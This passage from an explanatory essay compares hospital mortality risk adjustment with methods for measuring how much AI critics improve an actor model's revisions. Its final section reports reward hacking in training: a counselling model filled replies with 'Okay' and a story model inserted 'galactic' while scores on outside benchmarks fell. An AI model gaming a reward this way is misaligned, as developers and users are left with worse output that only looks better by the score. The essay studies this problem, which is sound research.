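This is good evidence that the fallacy occurs in practice, but not of how far it distorts a typical ratio. A reply in the same journal, *Monitoring mortality*, objected that the example of the two hospitals was extreme and artificial, and that the size of the effect is what matters. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* cites a finding that leaving comorbidity out of the calculation changed the ratio by more than five points at only 16% of English hospital trusts. Differences in recording comorbidity therefore probably don't double many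 real ratios. But that finding does not address emergency admissions, where Mohammed and colleagues found the larger discrepancies. They acknowledged that four hospitals were too few to generalise from and called for a national study.

### Four models, four sets of results

If adjustment worked well, competent analysts using the same records should reach similar conclusions about each hospital. Massachusetts tested this by giving four vendors of risk-adjustment methods identical information on 2,528,624 hospital discharges. *Variability in the measurement of hospital-wide mortality rates* (2010) reports that the results differed substantially. In 2006, 28 hospitals had more deaths than expected according to at least one method, but 12 of them had fewer than expected according to another.

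Part of the disagreement came from which patients each method included. One method used 28% of the discharges and another used 95%. Two methods selected such ill patients that they calculated death rates of 4.0% and 5.9%, compared with a state average of 2.1%. The methods also predicted different risks for the same patients. Correlations between the predictions of pairs of methods ranged from 0.46 to 0.70, where identical predictions would give 1.

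A hospital could therefore pass or fail depending on which vendor the state hired. The comparison does not show whether any of the four methods was right, because no one knew the hospitals' true quality.

### Chance in small hospitals

Even with perfect risk estimates, the number of deaths would vary by chance from year to year. If care at hospital B were exactly average, its deaths would fall between about 91 and 129 in 19 years out of 20. Its actual 88 is just outside that range, which is fairly good evidence of better care. At a hospital with the same mix of patients but a tenth of the size, the expected number would be 11 and anything from about 5 to 17 would be unremarkable, so a ratio of 0.80 would be very little evidence of better care.

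Dimick and colleagues deal with chance by moving each hospital's rate towards the average, a technique known as shrinkage:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = w \times \text{observed rate} + (1 - w) \times \text{average rate}$$

The weight $w$, called the reliability, is the share of the variation in observed rates that comes from real differences between hospitals rather than chance. It runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the number of patients. In the paper's example, two of a hospital's ten patients die after having part of the pancreas removed, a rate of 20% against a national average of 5%. With a reliability of 0.15, the hospital's estimated rate is $0.15 \times 20\% + 0.85 \times 5\%$, or about 7.2%.

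Researchers tested whether shrinkage helps by ranking hospitals on their 2003–2004 results and comparing those rankings with deaths in 2005–2006. Pancreatic surgery gave the clearest result. Half of the hospitals had done three operations or fewer. Before shrinkage, 428 hospitals were in the top fifth, and 403 of them had had no deaths. Over the next two years, 7.6% of patients at these 428 hospitals died. After shrinkage, all but 16 of the hospitals with no deaths moved to the middle of the ranking, and 2.7% of patients at hospitals in the new top fifth died over the next two years.

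Shrinkage made little difference for coronary bypass surgery, which hospitals perform far more often, except at hospitals with the fewest patients. It also did not help identify the worst hospitals for any of the three operations.

Shrinkage makes a dangerous small hospital look ordinary for some time, because it treats any small hospital as roughly average until there is enough evidence otherwise. It also corrects only for chance. If a hospital's patients are always sicker than its records suggest, a larger sample will make the wrong estimate look more certain.

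### The argument that outcomes are a poor proxy

Besides listing statistical faults, Lilford and colleagues argue that quality of care explains so little of the variation in outcomes that regulators should not use outcomes to punish or reward hospitals at all. They cite a systematic review that found a real but low correlation between the quality of clinical practice and hospital mortality, and modelling in which more than half of the hospitals with the worst care had death rates in the normal range.

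Suppose better care could have prevented 6 of every 100 deaths at an average hospital. A hospital with twice as many preventable deaths, and otherwise identical patients, would have 106 deaths where 100 were expected, a ratio of only 1.06. Chance alone often produces an excess of six deaths at a hospital of that size.

Staff also can't tell from a death rate what to change. Lilford and colleagues compare it to an essay returned with a grade but no comments. Staff who distrust the figures may spend their effort disputing them or, worse, moving patients into more severe categories on paper. Because many people treat each patient, outcomes are an especially poor guide to one doctor's work.

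They would judge hospitals on process instead, using standards such as whether patients with a broken hip have surgery within 24 hours. They suggest dividing the number of errors by the number of opportunities for error, not by the number of patients, because sicker patients give staff more opportunities to make mistakes. This partly corrects for severity without a model of who was likely to die. A process measure can also lead to improvement at every hospital that falls short, not just those with the worst death rates.

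Lilford and colleagues still consider outcomes useful for research and for detecting sudden changes, such as an outbreak of infection from a contaminated water supply, and they think the public has a right to see them. They also accept that outcomes may reflect care more closely in technically demanding specialities such as children's heart surgery. But they would use outcomes to judge hospitals only if someone first showed a strong correlation with quality, not merely a statistically significant one.

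### What happens when a hospital closes

Hospitals' own records can't show how much of an adjusted difference comes from care, because patients are not assigned to hospitals at random. *Are Hospital Quality Indicators Causal?* (Chandra, Dalton and Staiger, 2023) uses hospital closures as a substitute for random assignment, since a closure forces many patients to go elsewhere at once. Deaths in the area a hospital served should fall after it closes if its high adjusted death rate reflected poor care, but should stay the same if the rate reflected only how ill its patients were, since they will be just as ill at the next hospital.

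The study covered more than 30 million Medicare patients admitted between 1992 and 2015 with a heart attack, hip fracture, pneumonia, heart failure or stroke. It included 754 closures, about a quarter of them conversions to long-term care. Chandra and colleagues examined deaths and readmissions within 30 days, the cost of hospital care and the length of stay.

For each postcode area, they predicted how a closure would change the quality of the hospitals that residents used:

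$$E = s \times (q_{\text{others}} - q_{\text{closed}})$$

In this formula, $s$ is the closing hospital's share of the area's patients, $q_{\text{closed}}$ its adjusted rate, and $q_{\text{others}}$ the average rate of the remaining hospitals. Suppose a hospital with 17% of an area's patients and an adjusted death rate of 16% closes, and the others average 12%. Mortality in the area should fall by $0.17 \times (16 - 12)$, or 0.68 percentage points. The rate estimates exclude data from the year of closure and the years on either side of it, because otherwise the same deaths could have contributed to both the prediction and the result.

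Patients also change hospitals for other reasons, and healthier patients may choose different hospitals from sicker ones. Chandra and colleagues therefore used $E$ to isolate the part of each change in hospital quality that came from the closure. They then estimated the relationship between that change, $\Delta Q$, and the actual change in patients' risk-adjusted outcomes, $\Delta O$:

$$\Delta O = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \Delta Q$$

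The slope $\beta_1$ provides two tests. A measure has *predictive validity* if the slope is greater than zero, meaning that outcomes tend to move in the predicted direction. It has *forecast unbiasedness* if the slope is 1, meaning that outcomes also move by the predicted amount on average. If a measure predicts that the death rate will fall by one percentage point and the rate falls by only half a point on average, the slope is 0.5. The measure would still help someone choose between two hospitals, but it would make the difference between them look twice as large as it is.

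All four measures had predictive validity, with or without risk adjustment. The table gives Chandra and colleagues' summary of how far each measure overstated the real differences between hospitals.

| Measure | With risk adjustment | Without risk adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days | about 7% or less | 40% |
| Readmissions within 30 days | about 7% or less | 30% |
| Cost of hospital care | about 40% | 50% |
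| Length of stay | about 40% | 50% |

In the main analysis, the slope for adjusted mortality was about 0.93, so a predicted change of one percentage point corresponded to a real change of about 0.93 percentage points. The slopes for cost and length of stay were about 0.60. This contradicts the conventional view that resource use is easier to adjust than health outcomes.

The confidence intervals for deaths and readmissions were wide, so the true slope for mortality could be 1 or well below 0.93. In an online summary of the study, Dalton puts the overstatement at about 10%.

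Several checks support the claim that quality of care explains the changes. Patients' recorded characteristics did not change along with the predictions. Deaths rose suddenly when a low-mortality hospital closed and fell suddenly when a high-mortality one did. Allowing for longer journeys barely affected the estimates. But in more than three-quarters of the affected areas, the nearest hospital was no further away after the closure, so the results may not apply to isolated hospitals.

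One assumption is harder to check, which is that patients who lose a good hospital are not systematically better or worse at choosing the next one than patients who lose a bad hospital. If patients from good hospitals were better at finding other good ones, in ways the measures could not detect, their outcomes would worsen less than predicted and the slope would be misleading.

*Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality* (Doyle, Graves and Gruber, 2017) had earlier used ambulance companies' preferences for particular hospitals in a similar way, but it tested only predictive validity.

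### How much of the objection survives

In the closure study, adjustment reduced the overstatement of mortality differences from 40% to about 7%. This is strong evidence that adjusted death rates do not mostly reflect how ill the patients were. It also suggests that the constant risk fallacy does not usually make adjustment counterproductive, at least in Medicare records, because a serious case of the fallacy could have increased the overstatement.

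But Chandra and colleagues tested better measures than many of those Lilford and Mohammed criticised. They estimated quality separately for each illness, combined several years of data, and applied shrinkage that accounted for how many patients a hospital treated. Their results do not validate a single ratio for all of a hospital's patients in one year, such as the one that put George Eliot Hospital in the newspapers.

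Forecast unbiasedness is also a property of averages, so the slope can be 1 even when there are large errors for individual hospitals, provided that the errors balance out. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some hospitals are better than their forecast and some are worse. An insurer that steers thousands of patients towards hospitals with low adjusted mortality can tolerate such errors, because most of the patients will still benefit. A regulator deciding whether to penalise one hospital can tolerate much less error, and Lilford and colleagues object most to this use of outcomes.

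The two sides also define quality differently. Lilford and colleagues mean how well clinicians practise, judged against accepted standards, while Chandra and colleagues mean how much a hospital changes its patients' outcomes. A hospital might save more lives than its neighbour through surgical skill or quick recognition of complications, and a checklist may cover neither. A low correlation between checklist scores and mortality could therefore reflect flaws in the checklist as much as flaws in the death rate as a measure of quality.

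Chandra and colleagues conclude that valid outcome measures reduce the need for process measures. This is reasonable for a patient or insurer choosing a hospital, but outcome measures are much less helpful to the staff of a hospital with a poor ratio, who still have to find out which part of their care is failing.

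## Separating a critique's effect from the reviser's ability

To judge a critic by its results, developers need to know how good the revision would have been without the critique. They can measure this directly by asking the same actor to revise the same draft with no critique and scoring the result. A statistician judging a hospital, by contrast, has to estimate how many of its patients would have died under average care.

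Let $y_0$ be the draft, $y_c$ the revision written after reading critique $c$, and $y_\varnothing$ a revision by the same actor with no critique. Revision gain then splits into two parts:

$$S(y_c) - S(y_0) = [S(y_\varnothing) - S(y_0)] + [S(y_c) - S(y_\varnothing)]$$

The first bracket is the second-attempt gain, which the actor achieves without help. The second is the net critique effect, the only part the critic adds.

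Papers often report only the total gain from critique and revision. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained critics for mathematics. On a set of competition problems, a small actor's accuracy rose from 36.9% on first attempts to 48.6% after revision. The paper did not measure how much the actor would have improved by revising without critiques, so the critiques' share of those 11.7 points is unknown. Its comparison between critics is still informative because the actor was the same. Accuracy after revision reached 44.2% with a critic trained only on examples, so the better training method added 4.4 points.

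Both parts of the gain also depend on the draft, because a poor draft leaves more room for improvement and a good one is easier to damage. Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback as an Interface*, had seven open models translate sentences from parliamentary records, comment on one another's translations and revise their own. On an automatic metric scored out of 100, German-to-Chinese translations started at 70.9 and gained 3.3 points on average, while English-to-Spanish translations started at 87.6 and lost 5.0. The same seven critics would look helpful or harmful depending on which drafts a developer gave them.

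### Changing one model at a time

Kim and colleagues tested the critic and the actor separately on 1,000 writing tasks from the WritingBench benchmark. They first replaced a small critic with a larger one, keeping the draft and the actor the same. Then they replaced a small actor with a larger one, keeping the draft and the critique the same. An AI judge rated each critique without seeing the revision, then rated how closely the revision followed the critique. WritingBench's own evaluator scored the drafts and revisions. The table averages their comparisons and puts every rating on a 100-point scale.

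| Average change in | Larger critic, same actor (5 comparisons) | Larger actor, same critique (4 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the critique | +2.1 | – |
| How closely the actor followed it | −0.7 | +12.9 |
| Revision gain | +0.9 | +3.9 |

The larger critic got the higher rating in all five comparisons, but its critiques added only 0.2 to 1.5 points to the revision. A larger actor added 3.1 to 5.6 points using the same critique.

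One reason is that some advice is too ambitious for the actor, as with the love poem. For a martial-arts story, the larger critic recommended redesigning the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue together, and the actor carried out only isolated parts. This critique was rated higher than the smaller critic's (9.00 against 8.33 out of 10), but the actor followed it far less closely (3.50 against 8.75).

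The actor comparison is weak because a larger model would probably improve a smaller model's draft more even without a critique, and Kim and colleagues did not run that control. The ratings for following advice suggest that larger actors use critiques better, but they don't show how much of the 3.9 points comes from better use of critiques. The critic comparison avoids this problem because the actor's gain from a second attempt is the same whichever critique it receives. That gain cancels out, so the 0.9 points are a difference in the critiques' net effect.

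### Revising with no critique, or with the wrong one

Kim and colleagues did run the missing control in another experiment. The actor was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and its WritingBench drafts scored 72.33 on average. It revised every draft several times with the same settings, and only the feedback changed.

In one condition the actor revised its draft with no critique. In another it read a generic critique, identical for every draft, that asked for better correctness, clarity and relevance. In a third it read a real critique of a different draft. The researchers made these mismatched pairs by shuffling the critiques of their best critic, which they had trained with TAIScore, a reward based on the draft, critique and revision together. Shuffling kept the style and level of detail the same, but the advice no longer fitted the draft. The last column of the table shows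 each score minus the score for revising with no critique.

| Feedback | Revision score | Gain over draft | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | +0.97 | 0 |
| Generic critique | 73.34 | +1.01 | +0.04 |
| TAIScore critic, critique of another draft | 72.88 | +0.55 | −0.42 |
| Untrained critic, 120 billion parameters | 73.82 | +1.49 | +0.52 |
| Critic trained on ratings of its critiques | 74.23 | +1.90 | +0.93 |
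| Critic trained on whether the revision was better | 74.44 | +2.11 | +1.14 |
| TAIScore critic, matched critique | 75.11 | +2.78 | +1.81 |

About two-thirds of the untrained critic's gain would have happened without it. The TAIScore critic's raw gain is less than twice the untrained critic's, but its net effect is about 3.5 times as large. That ratio is rough, because Kim and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores and the divisor, 0.52, is small. In the earlier comparison of critic sizes, the extra 0.9 points from a larger critic is small compared with the effect of a larger actor, but it is more than the whole net effect of the 120-billion-parameter critic.

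The mismatched critiques did slightly worse than no critique. This is good evidence that the TAIScore critic's advantage comes from feedback specific to each draft, not from detailed feedback in general. Using the mismatched critiques as the baseline would put the TAIScore critic's effect at 2.23 points, but it would count the harm from irrelevant advice as a benefit of relevant advice. No critique is the better baseline for a developer deciding whether to use a critic.

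A critique's net effect can also be negative. When Liu and colleagues had models revise 2,700 translations with no feedback, the average score rose by 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.70). In the full experiment, revision after a critique lowered the average from 83.46 to 82.13. Subtracting the first change from the second suggests that the critiques themselves lowered the average by about 1.7 points, though this estimate is only approximate because the two samples differ.

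Part of the damage came from how much the critics wrote. Liu and colleagues had another model write short and long versions of 29,400 of the comments, instructed to keep the score, main issue and recommendation unchanged. Revisions scored 83.30 after the short version and 80.67 after the long one, and the short version led to higher scores for every combination of translator and language pair. In a smaller test, where the critics wrote the short or long comments themselves, the difference was 1.15 points. A critique's net effect therefore depends on its presentation as well as its judgment, and a developer who looked only at net effects might reject a perceptive critic for writing too much. These scores come from automatic translation metrics, not human ratings.

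Other researchers use different controls. In *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (2026), a model revised its ideas over two rounds, with either a critique or content-free feedback. None of the three kinds of critique changed the direction of the ideas more than the content-free feedback. For agents that work through a task in many steps, *No More Stale Feedback* compares critique-guided attempts with fresh attempts under the same limit on generated text. The critique-guided attempts gained more than the fresh ones at every stage of training, especially late in training. A fresh attempt controls fairly for the extra computation, but it discards the draft, so it doesn't show what the agent could have done by rereading its own work.

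### Several critiques of one draft

Developers who only want to rank critiques can do without the control. Suppose that the actor would score $b$ by revising a draft unaided, that critique $i$ has a net effect of $\tau_i$, and that $\varepsilon_i$ is random variation in the revision. Revision $i$ then scores $b + \tau_i + \varepsilon_i$. With four critiques of each draft, as in Kim and colleagues' training, subtracting the average score of the four revisions gives

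$$S_i - \bar{S} = (\tau_i - \bar{\tau}) + (\varepsilon_i - \bar{\varepsilon})$$

The term $b$ cancels because all four revisions had the same start, so it doesn't matter how hard the draft was to improve or how able the actor was. Nobody needs to record or even understand what made the draft difficult, whereas hospital statisticians have to model severity of illness from whatever the records contain.

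The ranking does not show whether any of the critiques helped. If the actor would score 75 without a critique, and 71, 72, 73 and 74 with the four critiques, then all four lowered its score, but training would still make the critique that led to 74 more likely.

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, tried to fix this. Their critic, Caddie, advises an agent partway through a task and is rewarded if the agent eventually succeeds. In one version, they subtracted from that reward the agent's average success without a critique, rather than its average across the group of critiques. On 20 validation tasks, this version improved quickly at first but later fell behind. They suggest that once most critiques are better than none, this baseline reinforces even the worst critique in a group. The curves have no measure of uncertainty, so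 the difference could be chance. Still, the group average is useful for training a critic to prefer its better critiques, and a developer can use the no-critique result to decide whether to use the critic at all.

### Critics trained for a different actor

Holding the actor fixed also means the result applies only to that actor. To test how much this matters, Kim and colleagues trained three critics from the same starting model, each with a different actor revising the drafts. They then used each critic to help train Qwen3-8B. For each training task, Qwen3-8B revised its own draft using the critic's advice. If a judge preferred the revision, the draft and revision could go into a training set that taught Qwen3-8B to write more like its revisions.

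| Actor the critic trained with | Gain | Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.63 | 75.96 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.75 | 75.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2.29 | 74.62 |
| No critic or further training | – | 72.33 |

The matched critic did best, by 0.88 and 1.34 points. But the gains themselves do not separate the critique's effect from the reviser's ability, because no condition trained Qwen3-8B on revisions it had made without a critique.

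The three actors are also ranked in order of size, so the ranking may instead arise because a critic learns more from working with a more capable actor, whichever actor uses the critic later. To rule this out, Kim and colleagues would have needed to test the same critics with Llama-3.2-3B and see whether the ranking reversed.

Polezhaev and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a critic's value depends on its actor. They trained a critic, Caddie, with an agent based on Qwen3-4B, which had to answer questions by combining facts from several of 20 supplied passages. Caddie raised the agent's success rate from 21.6% to 46.9%. They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B on the task itself, which brought it to 49.7% without a critic. Caddie added only 2.0 points to this improved agent's success rate. A new critic trained with the improved agent added 13.9 points, so the agent still had room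 to improve. Presumably the improved agent had already learned much of what Caddie advised. When the agents had to search Wikipedia instead, Caddie did about as well as the new critic, which had trained only on supplied passages.

### Reruns and their limits

AI developers can rerun the same case and assign critics to drafts at random, whereas hospitals can rarely assign doctors to patients at random. Developers can even shuffle the critiques among drafts, though the medical equivalent, giving each patient someone else's prescription, would be unthinkable.

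Even with random assignment, estimates of a critique's effect are noisy. If an agent succeeds with probability $q$ after reading a critique, its average success over $N$ independent reruns has variance $q(1-q)/N$. With $q = 0.5$ and 25 reruns, the standard error is ten percentage points. The reruns without a critique are just as noisy, so the standard error of the net effect is about 14 points. A developer therefore needs results from many tasks to measure a typical effect. Polezhaev and colleagues ran 200 questions eight times under each condition, and the new critic's 13.9-point gain still had a standard error of 2.35 points.

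Polezhaev and colleagues also tried to make the comparison less noisy. A language model picks each word partly at random, so they ran the agent with and without the critique using the same random numbers. Ideally, the two runs would then differ only where the critique mattered. But once the critique changes one word, the later random numbers no longer apply to the same decisions. They did not measure how much noise this removed.

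Rerunning a revision with a different critique is easy for an essay but can be hard for a software agent, which may have edited files and started programs before the critic comments. A fair comparison has to return all of these to their earlier state for each rerun. If the agent has changed something on an outside service, the developer may be unable to undo it. Critics may then have to be compared on different tasks, much as hospitals are compared on different patients, and a difference in results may come from the tasks rather than the critics.

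Comparing against revisions made without a critique also doesn't remove every bias in the judge that scores them. If the judge favours length, a critic that asks for more detail will still look better than it is, because the revisions without a critique stay short. Kim and colleagues partly addressed this for their training reward by having Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions. Where both judges had a preference between two critiques of the same draft, they agreed 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The reward therefore doesn't just reflect one model's preferences, but the two judges could still share a bias.

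A critique can have a large effect without being good criticism. Polezhaev and colleagues trained a critic on mathematics, and after a few hundred training steps it increasingly wrote out solutions for the actor to follow. The improvement was real, but it reflected the critic's ability to do mathematics rather than to assess someone else's attempt.

### Forecasting a critic's effect on a new actor

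Developers often choose a critic using results from one actor and then use it with another. The closure study by Chandra and colleagues suggests a way to test whether this works. When a hospital closure sent patients elsewhere, the researchers checked whether the patients' outcomes changed as much as the hospitals' past results predicted. Developers could likewise switch a new actor from one critic to another and check whether its revisions change as much as the critics' past results predict.

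A developer would first measure the net effects of many critics with existing actors, and shrink the noisiest estimates towards the average. The next step would be to assign the critics at random to new actors working on new drafts. For each pair of critics, let $\Delta\hat{\tau}$ be the difference between their earlier net effects, and $\Delta S$ the difference between a new actor's average scores under the two critics. The developer would then estimate

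$$\Delta S = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \Delta\hat{\tau}$$

If one critic's earlier effect was 3 points and another's was 1, the forecast is that a new actor will do 2 points better with the first critic. As with hospitals, a slope $\beta_1$ of 1 would mean such forecasts are right on average, and a slope near zero would mean the earlier results don't help predict how a new actor will do.

This would be simpler than the hospital study because a developer can assign critics at random instead of relying on a substitute such as a closure. Chandra and colleagues cite a closer precedent, a set of studies in which researchers randomly assigned schoolteachers to classes and found that pupils' test scores rose by as much as the teachers' earlier records predicted.

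No one appears to have run this test on AI critics. Polezhaev and colleagues tried three critics with four agents and also ran each agent alone, so their results allow a rough version of it. The table gives success rates on the questions with supplied passages. The other two critics, Qwen3-4B and the much larger Kimi K3, had instructions but no special training.

| Agent | Success with no critic | Change with Qwen3-4B critic | Change with Kimi K3 critic | Change with Caddie |
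|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used to train Caddie) | 21.6% | +1.7 | +7.6 | +25.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4% | +6.3 | +7.6 | +13.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | −1.3 | −5.5 | +9.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | −4.1 | −8.4 | +12.4 |

The first agent's results correctly predict that Caddie will be the best critic for the three new agents, but they overestimate the gain. The average gain was 11.6 points, or 46% of the predicted 25.3. A line fitted to all three critics has a slope of about 0.5. With Wikipedia searches, Caddie's average gain for the new agents was only 24% of the forecast. The first agent's results also don't reliably predict which of the two untrained critics is better. They put Kimi K3 5.9 points ahead of Qwen3-4B, but two of the three new agents did about 4 points worse with Kimi K3.

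Three critics are far too few for a reliable slope, and the forecasts and results come from the same 200 questions. The test also puts Caddie at a disadvantage, because the forecast uses the agent that Caddie trained with. A fairer forecast would average over several agents that weren't used in the training.

Critics' effects don't carry over in full from one agent to another, plausibly because different agents need different advice. Polezhaev and colleagues found that, on a set of difficult web-search questions, the smaller agent tended to stop before it had enough evidence, so it benefited most from suggestions for further searches. The larger agent tended to keep searching after it had found the answer, so it benefited most from advice to stop and answer.

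## How measures of results are gamed in hospitals and in AI training

A score that was a fair guide to quality can stop being one once it has consequences. Surgeons whose death rates appear in newspapers have a motive to lower those rates by any available means. An AI critic can learn to game its score without any motive, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever critiques score well, even poor ones. Process measures, such as how soon a hospital gives antibiotics, can also be gamed.

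The ratio of observed to expected deaths, $O/E$, falls when better care reduces deaths. But it also falls when a hospital raises $E$ by recording its patients as sicker, when it picks patients whose true risk is below the model's estimate, or when patients die where nobody counts their deaths.

### Making patients look sicker on paper

Suppose that under average care 2% of low-risk patients and 20% of high-risk patients die, and that a hospital has 40 deaths where 40 were expected. If its staff reclassify 100 low-risk patients as high-risk, expected deaths rise from 40 to 58, and the ratio of actual to expected deaths falls from 1.00 to 0.69, even though patients' care hasn't changed.

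In December 1990, New York's health department began publishing report cards on bypass surgery that gave each hospital's raw and risk-adjusted death rates (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003, *Is More Information Better?*). It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Green and Wintfeld reported in 1995 that hospitals had begun to record risk factors more often. If the patients were no sicker than before, some of New York's improvement in adjusted mortality came from a larger $E$ rather than fewer deaths.

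The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created a programme that penalises hospitals when too many Medicare patients return soon after discharge, initially for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Readmission rates then fell. But a study led by Andrew Ibrahim, a surgeon at the University of Michigan, attributed 63% of the reduction to the way hospitals coded diagnoses, according to the U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Hospital readmission reduction*. Ibrahim thought readmissions had dropped, but by less than it first appeared.

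Heavier coding isn't necessarily gaming, since hospitals may have started recording illnesses they used to leave out. In January 2011 Medicare began accepting more secondary diagnoses on each claim, and the government was also paying hospitals to adopt electronic records. *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* tests for a jump in recorded severity at that date, since patients as a group don't become sicker overnight. Correcting for the new claim format removes nearly half of the apparent fall in readmissions for the penalised conditions. Much of the coding effect can therefore be explained without a bad motive, but the adjusted rate is misleading whatever the motive.

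A critic can't game its score this way if its developer measures its net effect, because the score doesn't depend on any description of the draft's difficulty. The problem would return if developers adjusted scores for difficulty using the critics' own difficulty ratings.

A model trained on a reward model's score can pad its text much as a hospital can pad a patient's chart. A phrase that raises the score without helping the reader works like an extra diagnosis code. The difference is that a chart is separate from the patient, while a reward model scores the same text the user reads, so the text is both the record and the product.

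Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient. The reward came from a discriminative reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. They also periodically tested the model on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations. The reward kept rising over 200 training steps, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. In a second experiment, on short stories, the reward also kept rising while the score on an outside benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8.

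The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of the other experiment, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single "Okay" does no harm, as Baldo and colleagues point out, but the same opening in most replies is a fault. They retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, but this did not stop the gaming.

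The counselling model declined more on some measures than on others. Between the peak and the last quarter of training, its MindEval score for clinical accuracy fell from 3.66 to 3.54, while its score for avoiding communication problems specific to AI fell from 3.29 to 2.52. These figures are only as reliable as MindEval, which Baldo and colleagues treat as an estimate of true quality.

### Turning away the sickest patients

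Surgeons can also improve their measured results without falsifying records, by choosing healthier patients. Dranove and colleagues explain why risk adjustment doesn't remove the temptation to do this. A surgeon who has examined a patient knows more than the database contains, and can pick patients who are healthier than their records indicate. Weaker surgeons also have more reason to avoid hard cases if, as some evidence suggests, differences in skill matter most for the sickest patients.

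The remaining reason is bad luck, which matters even if the adjustment is right on average. Ten operations that each carry a 20% risk of death lead to two deaths on average, but there is about a 12% chance of four or more. If each carries a 2% risk, the chance of exceeding the average by two or more deaths is below 0.1%. A surgeon who fears coming last in a published ranking may therefore turn down riskier patients even though the adjustment accounts for their risk.

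Dranove and colleagues cite a survey by Schneider and Epstein in which 63% of cardiac surgeons said that, because of report cards, they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients.

To find out whether patients were worse off, Dranove and colleagues examined Medicare records from 1987 to 1994. Pennsylvania began publishing its own results in November 1992. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes over the same period in other states, so any trend that affected the whole country equally cancels out.

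Counting only the people who had bypass surgery would miss those whom surgeons turned away. The researchers therefore also followed almost 1.8 million older patients admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so publishing surgeons' results should have little effect on who is admitted with one. The researchers measured severity mainly by the cost of each patient's hospital care in the previous year.

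Between 1990 and 1994, bypass patients' previous-year costs fell by 7.0% in New York and Pennsylvania, the two report-card states. They fell by 1.6% in three nearby states and rose by 0.1% in all other states combined. Heart attack patients' previous-year costs rose by 8.5 to 9.4% in all three groups of states. Surgeons in the two report-card states were therefore operating on healthier people, even though heart attack patients in general were not getting healthier.

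The table shows the estimated effect of the report cards on patients' health in the following year, in percentage points. The ranges come from two assumptions about when New York's report cards took effect.

| Patients counted | Deaths | Readmissions with heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients | −1.0 to −1.2 | +0.1 to +0.3 |
| All heart attack patients | +0.45 | +0.5 |
| Heart attack patients not in hospital the year before | +0.1 to +0.4 | −0.2 |
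| Heart attack patients in hospital the year before | +0.4 to +0.8 | about +2 |

Report cards look beneficial in the first row and harmful in the last. The evidence on deaths among heart attack patients is weak, because the average increase was only marginally significant and the increase for sicker patients was significant under only one of the two assumptions. The evidence on heart failure is much stronger. Two percentage points is a large increase for the sicker patients, whose usual rate was 9.4%.

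The changes in treatment fit this pattern. The share of heart attack patients who had bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, and all of the increase was among healthier patients. Sicker patients also had fewer angioplasties, an alternative procedure that opens a blocked artery with a balloon. Hospitals seem to have become more cautious about any invasive treatment for sicker patients.

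Other researchers had credited the report cards with saving lives. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* summarises a study of patients aged 65 and over, in which New York had the lowest risk-adjusted bypass mortality of any state in 1992 and had improved significantly faster than the national average. Dranove and colleagues found a similar improvement among bypass patients in their own data, but they disagree about its cause. Patient selection better explains the poor results for heart attack patients, though some surgeons may also have improved.

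Dranove and colleagues followed at most the first four years of publication, and they say the long-run benefits could be large. They also found one immediate benefit, which was that more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. When they compared against only the three nearby states, the increase in hospital spending was no longer significant, but the increase in heart failure among sicker patients remained.

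California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness rather than by operation. Patients therefore counted towards a hospital's results even if it refused them an operation, so it gained much less by refusing. Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that doctors there changed whom they treated, and readmissions with heart failure fell by 0.6 points relative to states without report cards. But these report cards relied on less detailed records and may also have had less influence on doctors.

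Critic training resembles the California design because the developer chooses the drafts and the critic has to comment on all of them. Refusing patients therefore has no direct counterpart in training. A counterpart could appear later if a developer reported results only for the drafts that a critic chose to criticise.

### Leaving every draft alone, or changing every one

A critic can approve a draft without finding its faults, though it can't refuse to review one. Xi and colleagues found that rewards based only on revisions can encourage this or the opposite fault, demanding changes to work that is already correct. They compared three rewards on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The critic and the actor both started from a 3-billion-parameter model, and they trained only the critic.

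Let $r$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with $y_0$ the draft and $y$ the revision. The rewards are:

$$R_{\text{refine}} = r(y)$$

$$R_{\Delta} = r(y) - r(y_0)$$

$$R_{\text{correction}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r(y_0) = 0 \text{ and } r(y) = 1 \\ 0.2 & \text{if } r(y_0) = 1 \text{ and } r(y) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } r(y) = 0 \end{cases}$$

The first rewards a correct revision, the second rewards an improvement on the draft, and the third gives five times as much reward for correcting a wrong answer as for keeping a correct one.

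$R_{\Delta}$ and $R_{\text{refine}}$ should push the critic in the same direction, although $R_{\Delta}$ looks fairer because it gives no credit for a draft that was already correct. The draft is fixed before the critic writes anything, so subtracting $r(y_0)$ lowers the reward of every possible critique of that draft by the same amount and doesn't change the margin between a better critique and a worse one.

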